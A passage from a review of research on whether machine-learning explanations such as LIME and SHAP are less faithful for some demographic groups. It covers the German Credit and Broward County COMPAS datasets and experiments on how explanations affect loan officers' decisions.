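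The largest gap in the study also depended on how the training data was balanced. About 95 percent of the law students passed the bar, and models trained on the raw records predicted that almost everyone would. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore repeated the records of students who failed until the two outcomes were equally common. Without this step, the neural network's mean gap between racial groups fell from 12.2 points to 2.9, while the logistic regression's rose from 1.5 to 4.6, so the simpler model had the larger gap.

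Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gaps were greater than zero over five runs. But the mean gap between groups averages absolute differences, so random variation alone will make it positive in almost every run. In the data on defendants, each test set had about 615 people. If the surrogate matched 95 percent of the model's predictions in each of two equally sized groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.4 points. The measured gap of 2.4 points is not far above that, whereas the gap of 20.6 points in the much larger income dataset is far too big to be due to chance.

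The researchers also tested two kinds of global surrogate, a small decision tree and an additive model. Across the 16 combinations of dataset, black box and surrogate, fidelity was lowest for the largest group in 7, the smallest group in 6, and a group of intermediate size in 3. These results do not fit the idea that explanations are less accurate for minorities simply because those groups are smaller.

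In the invented lending example, a fidelity gap of 15 points led to 4.5 extra errors per 1,000 people. Under the same assumptions about loan officers, a gap of 2.4 points would lead to 0.7 extra errors per 1,000, and a gap of 20.6 points to 6.2. These figures are not estimates for real lenders, because the gaps come from data on defendants and census records, and Dai and colleagues did not express their German Credit results as a share of unfaithful explanations.

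### Why the two studies disagree about SHAP

Balagopalan and colleagues found no fidelity gap between groups for SHAP when it used all the inputs. Dai and colleagues, however, found significant differences between groups in 30 percent of their comparisons for SHAP. Only integrated gradients had a higher rate, at 33 percent. The rate was 11 percent for LIME and 4 percent for MAPLE.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Balagopalan and colleagues compared the surrogate's prediction with the black box's. SHAP's numbers always add up to the black box's prediction, so it scores perfectly for every group on this measure. Dai and colleagues looked at which inputs ranked highest, and the total does not determine that ranking.

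A low score on their measures does not prove that SHAP is wrong either. Suppose a model adds 6 points of risk for each late payment, 4 for each recent credit application and 2 for each $1,000 borrowed. The typical applicant has no late payments, one recent application and a $5,000 loan.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | 0 |
| Recent applications | 3 | 3 |
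| Loan | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| SHAP: late payments | 12 | 0 |
| SHAP: applications | 8 | 8 |
| SHAP: loan size | 0 | 8 |
| Agreement with the two largest weights | 100% | 50% |

Both explanations correctly show why the applicant's risk differs from the typical applicant's. The second scores lower because late payments have the largest weight in the model but did not affect this person's result. If more women than men have clean payment records, SHAP will appear less faithful for women. This probably explains why SHAP and integrated gradients, which also measure each input from a starting value, were the only methods with significant gaps in top-five agreement on German Credit. SHAP can also score worse on the prediction gap, because a small change to an input with a large weight moves the prediction even if the person's value is typical.

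The better measure depends on the user. An underwriter who wants to know why an applicant scored badly needs the contributions that SHAP calculates. An applicant who wants to avoid a worse score next time also needs to know that a late payment would lower the score by 6 points.

In the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, SHAP scored perfectly when it used all the inputs, but gaps between groups appeared when they limited it to a subset. LIME's gaps also tended to be larger with fewer inputs. A lender that lists only four or five reasons in its notices therefore cannot assume that SHAP's adding-up rule makes those explanations equally accurate for all groups.

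### Later measurements

Researchers have since extended this work, mostly to text. Dhaini and colleagues applied six explanation methods to five small language models and compared inputs about men and women on seven measures. Of 5,040 runs, 72.4 percent showed a statistically significant difference, far more than the 5 percent expected by chance. In 54.8 percent, the average scores also differed by at least a fifth of a standard deviation. A difference that size can be modest, though Dhaini and colleagues call it considerable. If scores follow a bell curve and the averages differ by exactly that much, a random input from the better-served group scores better than one from the other group only 56 percent of the time.

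Half of the datasets in the main experiments also used gender as the prediction target, which is an extreme case. The COMPAS data, which the researchers turned into short phrases such as "3 priors" and "under 45", are closer to a real decision. On two standard measures, which track how the prediction changes when words are deleted, 63 percent of the COMPAS runs showed a significant difference in faithfulness. On two gentler versions, which weaken words instead of deleting them, fewer than 40 percent did. The ranking of methods also differed from the one Dai and colleagues found in 2022, when integrated gradients came out worst. Here, SHAP and LIME had considerable differences more often than integrated gradients did. A lender therefore can't choose a method just because it treated groups most evenly in someone else's test.

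Van den Bulck and colleagues corrected for multiple tests when they compared language models' written versions of SHAP explanations. On German Credit, GPT-4o mini correctly identified the most important input for 90 percent of men and 65 percent of women. It tended to put the applicant's checking account first whatever SHAP showed, and SHAP ranked that input first for 57 percent of the men and 38 percent of the women. The gap arose when the language model rewrote the explanation, so a test of the SHAP numbers alone would miss it.

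Language models that explain their own decisions may have similar gaps. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the quality of these explanations varied with the demographic group of the person being judged, even though no user had expressed a preference that the explanations might have been tailored to.

*GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) compares how stable explanations are across groups. It averages the SHAP and LIME attributions for each case, then adds random noise to the inputs and measures how much the combined explanation changes. For the credit card applicant, averaging would turn LIME's 13 and 9 points and SHAP's 11.5 and 7.5 into 12.25 and 8.25. Averaging can make explanations steadier, but a steady explanation can still be wrong, so this measure can supplement a fidelity test but not replace it.

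None of these studies measured fidelity gaps on a modern lender's records. Balagopalan and colleagues also did not test combined groups such as Black women, because the samples were too small. An explanation method could be accurate on average for women and for Black applicants but inaccurate for Black women. Popoola and Sheppard describe a newer measure for such combined groups that uses statistical methods to make estimates for small subgroups more stable.

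### Where the gaps come from

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used simulated data to test possible causes one at a time. The researchers created 20,000 artificial people in two groups of equal size, trained logistic regressions and neural networks, and explained the predictions with LIME. The table shows how the gap between groups, in percentage points, changed for the neural network as each problem got worse.

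| Problem in the training data | Network without group membership | Network with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| One group's share falls from 50% to 5% | stays at 0.2 | never above 1.6 |
| Training data cover only 20% of one group's range on an input, instead of all of it | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 4.5 |
| An input's link to the outcome differs between groups, moderately → strongly | 3.7 → 27.6 | 1.5 → 5.9 |

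Having few records from one group mattered little in itself. The largest gaps arose when the same input predicted different outcomes for different groups. For example, frequent changes of address might signal financial trouble among older borrowers but be normal among younger ones. A model without access to age would have to infer it from other inputs, such as length of credit history, and switch between the two patterns accordingly. LIME's straight line would fit badly near the switch. Something similar probably happened in the simulation, where a network could largely infer a person's group from the other two inputs.

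Lenders face a dilemma because they generally leave protected attributes out of their models, which can widen the gap in explanation accuracy between groups. In the simulation, leaving out group membership made the gap nearly five times as large when the groups' patterns differed strongly, but smaller when the training data covered only part of one group's range. Leaving out another important input also widened the gap, from 0.1 to 1.6 points when that input had a strong effect.

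For the logistic regressions, the fidelity gap between groups never exceeded 0.6 points, even when the groups' patterns differed strongly. A straight-line model cannot learn two opposite patterns without help, so the small gap does not make these models better. As the patterns moved further apart, the models' predictive performance differed more between the two groups. LIME could still explain the models faithfully, so an equal-fidelity audit would have passed them.

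Results on real data only partly matched the simulation. On the census records, Mhasawade and colleagues found that leaving sex out of the network narrowed the gap between men and women from 7.8 to 6.7 points, and leaving out nationality narrowed the nationality gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points. The simulation had suggested that both gaps would widen. The researchers suggest that the relationships in the real data are more complicated than the ones they simulated. They tested only LIME, so their findings may not apply to SHAP.

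To test whether the black box itself contributed to the gaps, Balagopalan and colleagues retrained two neural networks to make more equal predictions across groups. For decision-tree surrogates on the law-school data, retraining cut the mean gap in yes-or-no agreement from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the gap in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0, and the network itself became much worse at prediction, with its AUC falling from 0.83 to 0.62. A surrogate can easily imitate a model that predicts a pass for nearly everyone, and can do so equally well for every group.

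They also tried removing inputs that reveal group membership. When the models used ten intensive-care measurements that barely predicted a patient's sex, gaps in yes-or-no agreement fell to 0.6 points or less. This supports the idea that proxies contribute to fidelity gaps. However, these models predicted death for only about 3 percent of patients, which made agreement easy. Gaps in AUC of up to 6.6 points also remained.

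### Attempts to narrow the gaps

One remedy is to retrain the explanation and leave the black box unchanged. Balagopalan and colleagues had LIME fit its formula twice, and the second time they gave more weight to the altered copies of the case where the first formula had disagreed with the black box. This method doesn't require knowing anyone's group membership, which is useful to lenders that don't collect it. For neural networks, it narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets but made no difference on the fourth, which covers defendants. On the income data, gaps of 1 to 2 points in AUC remained.

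For decision-tree surrogates, repeating records from smaller groups until every group was equally represented did not reliably narrow the gap in explanation quality. In the intensive-care data, it made the gap substantially larger when the black box was a logistic regression. This is less surprising because the group with the worst explanations was often the largest, so extra weight for smaller groups can go to people who already have better explanations.

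Balancing the black box's own training data also had mixed effects. For LIME on neural networks, the mean gap between groups fell from 12.2 to 6.7 points on the law-school data but rose from 2.4 to 4.6 points on the defendant data. A lender would have to test any such remedy on its own model and applicants before relying on it.

A lender can also check each explanation before anyone sees it. LIME's formula makes its own prediction for the applicant, which software can instantly compare with the black box's prediction. If they fall on opposite sides of the approval threshold, the software can fit the formula again or warn the underwriter. This would catch every failure of the kind that Balagopalan and colleagues counted for LIME, but not a formula that matches the black box's prediction by giving weight to the wrong inputs. If the software withheld the failed explanations, the group with lower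 fidelity would get fewer explanations instead of worse ones.

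## What the German Credit and COMPAS data can show

Many measurements of explanation quality come from two datasets, German Credit and the Broward County data known as COMPAS. Both are standard test cases in research on fair algorithms. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counted 81 papers that used COMPAS and 35 that used German Credit. Only a dataset from the 1994 US census was more popular. Both datasets have flaws that limit what researchers can conclude from a gap between groups.

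### A thousand loans from the 1970s

German Credit describes 1,000 loans from a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg supplied the version most researchers use, according to its documentation, *German Credit data*. Each record has 20 inputs, including the loan's size, length and purpose, the borrower's savings, job, housing and age, and whether the borrower had a telephone line. The label shows whether the borrower kept to the contract.

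Some inputs already contain a judgement about the borrower. According to a Universität Hamburg codebook for what appear to be the same loans, the codes for non-numerical inputs are points based on the views of experienced loan officers. A model trained on these codes partly learns how loan officers ranked borrowers half a century ago.

Everyone in the German Credit data received a loan, so the data include none of the rejected applicants whom adverse action notices and recourse are meant to help. When Ustun and colleagues used the data to study recourse, they calculated how borrowers the bank had accepted could reverse a rejection by a model the bank never used.

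The data also overstate how often borrowers default. They contain 700 good loans and 300 bad ones, because whoever drew the sample included a far larger share of bad loans than the bank had. Suppose the bank's true default rate was 5 percent. If a model trained on the sample gave someone a 50 percent risk of default, their true risk would be about 11 percent.

In a logistic regression, this kind of oversampling mainly shifts the starting value, not the weights, so it should have little effect on whether an explanation names the inputs with the largest weights. It does affect the prediction gap, which tends to be larger for people whose predicted risk is near 50 percent.

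### Why German Credit cannot show differences between men and women

In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published South German Credit, a corrected version of the German Credit data. The original documentation had given many codes the wrong meaning. For example, it reversed the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5 percent of the borrowers appeared to be German.

The most damaging mistake concerns sex, which the data combine with marital status in a single input. The original documentation reserves one code for women who are married, separated or divorced. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the same code also covers single men, so nobody can recover the borrower's sex from it. None of the 1,000 borrowers in the original data has the code that the old documentation lists for single women, which suggests that Grömping is right.

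Researchers who follow the old documentation count 310 women and 690 men. By Grömping's code table, the 310 include an unknown number of single men, and the 690 include 92 single women. If explanation quality differs by sex but not by marital status, then

measured gap = true gap × (share of women among the 310 − share of women among the 690)

The second share is 92/690, or about 13 percent. The first is unknown, so the same true gap could produce very different measurements.

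| Women among the 310 | Measured gap if the true gap is 10 points |
|---|---|
| All 310 | 8.7 |
| 155 | 3.7 |
| 31 | −0.3 |

The error could also create a gap where none exists. If explanations are worse for single people of both sexes, the two groups will probably differ even though sex makes no difference.

The 12 significant differences that Dai and colleagues reported between men and women in German Credit are therefore not evidence about sex, and neither is the gap that Van den Bulck and colleagues found in GPT-4o mini's explanations of the same data. Both results may reflect real differences between two groups of borrowers, but each group could contain many men and many women.

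Wrong labels can also make a sensible model look absurd. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that having no known savings could count in an applicant's favour, and that GPT-4o mini always presented this effect wrongly. In Grömping's code table, the code that the old documentation labels as unknown or no savings means savings of at least 1,000 marks, so the predictive model was probably right to treat it as a good sign. The test still shows that a cheap language model may contradict SHAP values that look implausible, although here they looked implausible because of the wrong label.

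Even with correct labels, 1,000 loans would be too few to reveal a modest gap. Dai and colleagues tested explanations on a fifth of the data at a time, or 200 people, of whom about 62 would count as women. If explanations were faithful for 80 percent of the people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 12 points in one test.

### The Broward County data are not COMPAS

The COMPAS tool draws on 137 questions, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that made it famous. Defendants answer some, and officials fill in the rest from criminal records. The dataset that researchers call COMPAS consists of the records ProPublica compiled to audit the tool.

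ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters built the dataset. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and searched for later arrests up to 1 April 2016. They matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of the 400 cases they checked.

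Most researchers use a smaller file of 7,214 people, which ProPublica made to study new arrests. About 51 percent of them are Black, 34 percent are white and 81 percent are men. The label records whether the person went to jail for a new alleged offence within two years. ProPublica left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

The published files have about 50 variables, including age, sex, race, the current charge, past offences and the COMPAS scores. They lack several factors that COMPAS uses, such as its scales for drug problems and for education and work, so nobody can rerun COMPAS on them. Most researchers don't aim to. Dai and colleagues, for example, trained their own models on the Broward records and explained those. The differences they found between racial groups are in the explanations of these experimental models, so they don't show how well anyone could explain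 COMPAS.

### The missing cutoff

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in the two-year file. ProPublica needed two years of records to confirm that someone had gone that long without a new arrest, so it dropped people assessed after 1 April 2014 who had no new arrest. But it kept people assessed after that date who did have one. The file therefore contains 998 extra people, all with new arrests, whom Barenstein removed.

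| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| New arrest within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| – Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| – white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| People with medium or high scores who had a new arrest | 61% | 52% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of predicting no new arrest for anyone | 54.9% | 63.8% |

Barenstein suggests that the mistake may have limited practical importance, because the companies that develop risk scores are unlikely to have made a similar one. COMPAS's measured accuracy also hardly changes. But the last two rows, which follow from Barenstein's counts, show that its advantage in accuracy over a rule that flags nobody falls from about 10 percentage points in ProPublica's file to 2 in the corrected file.

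This weakens the best-known evidence for replacing black boxes. The three simple rules that matched COMPAS were right about 66 percent of people, probably in data with the same mistake. If a rule that flags nobody is right almost as often, the tie shows little about the value of either tool. However, COMPAS does rank people better than chance, and accuracy is a crude measure because it treats a missed arrest and a false alarm as equally bad.

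The mistake could also affect fidelity measurements. A model trained on the corrected file would predict no new arrest for more people, which makes its predictions easier for a surrogate to match. Gaps in yes-or-no agreement might therefore change even if the explanation method stayed the same.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had given medium or high scores to 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white ones. Among people with a new arrest, it had given low scores to 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white ones. Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, disagreed and replied that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. The groups were close on that measure, as 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white ones with medium or high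 scores had a new arrest. An imperfect tool cannot equalise all these rates when one group is arrested again more often than the other, and in ProPublica's file 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white ones had a new arrest. If a tool flags 65 percent of the people in each group who will have a new arrest, and 61 percent of those it flags go on to have one, then out of 1,000 people in each group it wrongly flags 212 of the 490 Black defendants with no new arrest (43 percent) and 162 of the 610 white ones (27 percent).

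### Rearrest and reoffending

Both sides in that dispute used arrests to measure reoffending. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that this can bias the data, because the police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. Suppose 40 percent of people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and the police arrest 90 percent of those offenders in the first group and 60 percent in the second. The data will show new arrests for 36 percent of the first group and 24 percent of the second. An auditor who has only these data cannot tell that the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

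Records of past arrests have the same problem. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. In Mayson's experience, three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city, but were a serious warning sign for a white man. In the simulation by Mhasawade and colleagues, the largest fidelity gaps arose when the link between an input and the outcome differed between groups. The Broward data could hide such a difference, because three past arrests might predict another arrest equally well for both men even if they predict another crime much better for one of them.

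Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the model, so a fidelity gap does not depend on whether the label is right. But a faithful explanation can still mislead a judge. If it correctly attributes a high score to past arrests, the judge may think the score predicts crime, when the model was trained to predict only arrests.

Bao and colleagues also point out that people whom a judge keeps in jail have little chance of being arrested again, and that the data do not clearly show who was released before trial. The two-year period also continues after many cases have closed, although a pretrial tool should concern only the time before trial. They advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a general test of new fairness methods or to draw broad conclusions about criminal justice from such data alone.

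### What neither dataset records

German Credit and the Broward data do not record anyone seeing an explanation of a prediction. The German bank made its loans decades before LIME and SHAP existed. Broward judges may have seen COMPAS scores, but the data do not show whether a score changed a decision, let alone whether an explanation did.

The German Credit and COMPAS data can test only the first step in Dai and colleagues' argument, that explanations may be worse for some groups. They cannot show whether a loan officer or judge would notice the difference, act on it, or treat anyone worse as a result.

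### The defence of a shared test

Researchers can compare methods more easily by testing them on the same data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on conflicting definitions of fairness, accepts the objections of Bao and colleagues but still reports results on COMPAS, because it improves a method that earlier researchers tested on that dataset. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge the dataset's limits, but argue that they can use it because they do not claim to have achieved fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* adds that using familiar data gives readers some reassurance that researchers did not invent records to suit their method.

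Bao and colleagues reply that reusing popular datasets can also spread bad experiments. A researcher who leaves one out risks rejection by reviewers, so even a flawed dataset is hard to abandon. Some researchers add a new dataset in the week or less that a conference gives them to answer reviewers, so they have little time to learn where the records came from.

The defence is reasonable for testing whether one explanation method matches a model better than another, but much weaker for estimating how large a gap would be in a bank or court. Balagopalan and colleagues found that balancing the training data can narrow gaps on one benchmark and widen them on another.

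Results can also depend on which models the researchers happen to train. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models trained on standard fairness data had very different error rates for different groups. Combining many models removed most of the unfairness. On COMPAS, the difference in false alarm rates between groups fell to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, and on German Credit the groups became statistically equivalent. The paper measured unfairness in predictions, but gaps in explanation quality might be just as sensitive to the choice of models, so studies with only five splits of the data should be read with caution.

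Some conclusions hold despite these problems. The explainable boosting machine's good performance on German Credit is still evidence about its accuracy, because mislabelling a code does not change the calculations. The Broward results still show that explanations of a model trained on real records can be less faithful for one racial group, at least where the gap is too large to be due to chance. However, the German Credit results by sex cannot be treated as findings about men and women.

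### Newer and larger datasets

The Taiwanese credit card records would be an easy improvement on German Credit for studying differences between men and women. They cover 30,000 customers in 2005 and record each customer's sex. If a fifth of them were used as a test set, and explanations were faithful for 80 percent of people, chance would usually produce a gap between men and women of no more than about 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for German Credit. The records are still old, and they leave out people the bank refused a card. The Lending Club data are newer but do not include borrowers' race or sex.

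US mortgage data fill some of these gaps. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most mortgage lenders report applicants' race and sex, whether they approved the loan, and up to four reasons if they refused it. Of these sources, this one comes closest to a record of explanations used in practice. But the public files omit credit scores and later repayment, so nobody can use them to check whether the reasons were accurate or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

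For a 2021 forecasting contest, the US National Institute of Justice released records of more than 25,000 people on parole in Georgia, including their race, sex and new arrests over three years. The sample is larger than ProPublica's, but the label still records arrests. Bao and colleagues suggest well-designed simulations for researchers who only want to test a method. These researchers can then set the true rate of offending and the chance of arrest separately, so they know exactly how recorded arrests differ from actual offending.

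Explanation research from 2025 and 2026 has only partly moved beyond German Credit and COMPAS. Schwartz and colleagues used Lending Club loans, and Kanziga and colleagues used the Taiwanese records, but mainly to compare how well models predict. To compare explanations between groups, Van den Bulck and colleagues still used German Credit, and Dhaini and colleagues still used COMPAS.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, also started from ProPublica's records for an experiment on parole decisions. They assigned copies of each criminal history to Black and white men and women, so that race and sex no longer predicted a new arrest. This let them separate the participants' own bias from bias in the records. But they generated the explanations with random numbers, so their experiment cannot show how people respond when a real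 explanation method is less accurate for one group.

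## How explanations change lending decisions

Experiments can show how an explanation changes a decision, which the German Credit data and the Broward County records cannot. Researchers have run several on lending, some with people recruited online and others with working loan officers.

Noticing a model's bias, overriding the model and narrowing the approval gap between groups are separate outcomes. Suppose a model recommends loans for 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and its explanations show that it treats being a woman as a risk. A loan officer may notice this and follow the model anyway. Or she may distrust the model and approve ten more men and ten more women, which raises the totals to 70 and 50 but leaves the gap at 20 points. The gap narrows only if she overturns more of the women's rejections than of the men's.

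### A model built to disadvantage women

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured all three outcomes. They took about 14,000 real loans from the US website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented sex, so that 40 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men had repaid on time. They trained logistic regressions on these records, with one version using the applicant's sex and another instead using the applicant's university, which was a proxy for sex because some of the universities were women's colleges.

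The 350 participants were US adults recruited online. Each judged ten applicants, five women and five men, and saw the model's prediction for each one. The model always predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. For 206 participants, the screen also showed how much each listed input counted for or against the applicant. These numbers came directly from the model's weights, so they were accurate for both women and men, but the screen left out nine of the model's less intuitive inputs. The researchers then told all the participants about the model's bias and asked them to judge ten more applicants.

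The table shows how each step changed the results. Participants rated fairness on a scale from 1 to 5. "Approved" means the participant expected the applicant to repay on time. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Change | Model's bias | Fairness rating | Women approved (points) | Men approved (points) | Women's approval rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | Sex | −0.89* | −13* | −4 | −0.13* |
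| Adding explanations | University | +0.11 | −7* | 0 | −0.10* |
| Then revealing the bias | Sex | −0.01 | +8* | +2 | +0.09 |
| Then revealing the bias | University | −0.43* | +7* | 0 | +0.10* |
| Then revealing the bias and the proxy | University | −0.66* | +10* | −3 | +0.16* |

Explanations helped people notice that the model was unfair when it used sex directly, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women. A fall of 13 percentage points among five women is equivalent to about two in every three participants rejecting one more woman.

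Participants who saw no explanations approved more women than the model recommended, and explanations brought decisions closer to the model's recommendations. Some participants based their view of a college on the chart, including one who wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". People who saw no explanation relied on their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College, which is co-educational.

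This result complicates Dai and colleagues' expectation that accurate explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. Participants would probably have approved more women if they had seen explanations only for men. A missing explanation differs from an inaccurate one, but the result shows that the group with better explanations does not necessarily get better treatment.

The study's design probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers counted a "neutral" answer as agreeing with the model. A participant who saw that the model had marked a woman down for her sex, and then felt unable to decide, therefore counted as following its bias. Several participants wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, and those who mentioned it when judging women tended to choose either approval or "neutral".

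Accuracy also rose when explanations accompanied the models, by 4 points for the model that used sex and by 2 points for the model that used the university. Because the researchers had invented the applicants' sexes, they had to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and they built the 40 and 60 percent repayment rates into that estimate. Anyone who rejected more women would therefore tend to score as more accurate. Whether those rejections were mistakes depends on whether the lower repayment rate reflects how women really repay or a biased history. The researchers meant it to simulate a biased history.

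### Telling people about the bias

After the first ten applicants, participants learned that the model had approved 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. They also read a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines that the lower approval rate should be at least 80 percent of the higher one. Some participants whose model used the applicant's university also saw a chart of which universities were associated with women. The others read only that a model can discriminate through proxies, for example by using postcodes as a proxy for race.

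Among participants who saw explanations, these messages raised approvals of women by 7 to 10 points and barely changed approvals of men. They worked best when participants also learned which colleges were proxies. Even then, some participants could not remember which colleges admitted only women, and others trusted the model regardless, including one who reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

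But the messages mostly offset the harm the explanations had done. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who were given explanations and told about the bias with people who were given neither. The ratio of women's to men's approval rates differed between these groups by no more than 0.03 in either direction, and none of the differences was significant. A lender that introduced both at once would have made its staff more aware of the bias without making their decisions more equal.

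The messages may also have worked partly as instructions, because they told participants that decision-makers "should follow the 80% rule". Some of the change could also come from practice, because no comparison group judged a second set of applicants without receiving some version of the message.

It is also unclear whether the messages work without explanations. Among people who were not given explanations, revealing the bias did not significantly change the ratio for either type of model. But those groups were smaller, with about 50 people each, and the estimated improvement for the model that used sex was 0.09, the same as among people with explanations.

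### Real loans, and explanations people chose not to see

Participants in that experiment had no money at stake and could not avoid the explanations. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) changed both conditions. People recruited online acted as loan officers for a private US lender making real $10,000 loans. An AI model had rated one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. According to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants could follow the model and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. A participant's choice took effect if the lender randomly drew their response. The planned sample was 2,500 participants.

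Half the participants were to receive a bonus that depended on the loans, and the other half a bonus that did not. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, gives the first as a dollar if the borrower repaid and the second as a fixed 50 cents. The explanations came in three versions. The first described in general terms how the model worked, the second added SHAP values for the borrower's finances, and the third also included SHAP values for race and gender.

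Explanations that revealed a penalty for being non-white or female made people more likely to override the model. The share who treated the two borrowers equally rose by 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6 percent, which implies it went from about 18 to 26 percent. Participants' beliefs about the model's accuracy did not account for the change. Most people still followed the model, even after seeing that race and gender had raised the risk score.

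Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants chose to see the risk scores, but about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the predictions but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. This difference in avoidance was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the model for fairness.

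Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Someone who wants the bonus can approve only the low-risk borrower with a clear conscience, as long as she doesn't know why the other borrower is high-risk. When the researchers replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. This supports the interpretation that people were avoiding what the explanation might reveal rather than the extra reading.

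But this motive explains only part of the avoidance. About 55 percent of participants skipped the explanation, while the difference due to the bonus was about 9 percentage points. Many people with nothing to gain from ignorance also skipped it, perhaps because they were busy or expected to learn little.

An optional explanation has less effect overall when some people choose not to see it. If an explanation raises overrides by 7.4 points among those who see it, and 45 percent choose to see it, overrides rise by about 3.3 points overall. The true figure could be higher if the people who look care most about fairness, or lower if they mainly want to check that the model is sound.

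Other participants could reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation, at a small cost to themselves. According to Altiorem, they took an average of 13.3 percent of earnings from people whose bonus depended on repayment, and their penalties were 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. A bank might therefore discourage officers from avoiding explanations by recording who opens them, but this could not make officers act on what they read.

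People also undervalue explanations when fairness is not an issue. In a second experiment, participants judged a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made an explanation more valuable, because it would show whether the label rested on the employment gap, and was therefore probably wrong, or on something else, and still stood. But the amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only after a short tutorial took them through this reasoning.

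The argument that human reviewers can correct a black box with information it lacks depends partly on whether they look at its explanations. An underwriter who already knows that a bank error caused an applicant's late payments may not look at the explanation that would show whether those payments strongly affected the score.

The design made overriding the model unusually easy. Participants could approve both loans, so helping the high-risk borrower did not hurt the other, whereas a lender with a limited budget may have to choose. Participants also had no more than a dollar at stake. US law generally forbids lenders from using race or sex, so a real model is more likely to discriminate through proxies, which participants in the Prosper experiment failed to notice.

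### Loan officers who saw the algorithm's reasons

Working loan officers know more about borrowers than study participants recruited online, and their decisions affect their careers. In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicants, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. The evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four conditions.

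Lu explains in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's main explanatory signals. The experiment therefore tested explanations, not just encouragement to be sceptical, although the article introduces it as one in which officers made better decisions when encouraged to question the AI.

Seeing the rationale made evaluators more likely to override the algorithm when it was wrong, without making them disagree with it much more often overall. They disagreed mainly when the factors the algorithm highlighted did not fit together. For example, it might recommend rejecting a borrower and list a steady income and a clean payment record among the main reasons. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, because the algorithm was already highly accurate.

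This is the best evidence from lending for the mechanism Dai and colleagues describe, in which explanations expose a model's mistakes. But because the main trigger was a visible contradiction, evaluators would be less likely to catch a mistake when the reasons given for it look plausible.

An unfaithful explanation could also create contradictions that are not in the model. Suppose the algorithm rejects a borrower because of heavy debts, but the explanation wrongly gives the borrower's steady income as the reason. The loan officer may then override a sound recommendation. If this happened more often in one group, officers would overrule more correct predictions about that group. Balagopalan and colleagues assumed this kind of harm in their simulation of law-school admissions, but Wang and colleagues did not test for it.

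Lu describes the results as fairer because evaluators working with the algorithm wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers, without approving significantly more bad ones. This benefits good borrowers, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. If wrongful rejections fell from 10 to 6 per 100 good borrowers in one group and from 10 to 9 in another, both groups would be better off, but a gap of 3 percentage points would open between them.

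A companion paper, *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), describes a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the algorithm's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the algorithm alone, and gender gaps narrowed. Lu and Zhang attribute this to rethinking. They argue that the explanations drew evaluators' attention to new features, which they connected with others they had overlooked, and that this helped them correct the algorithm's mistakes.

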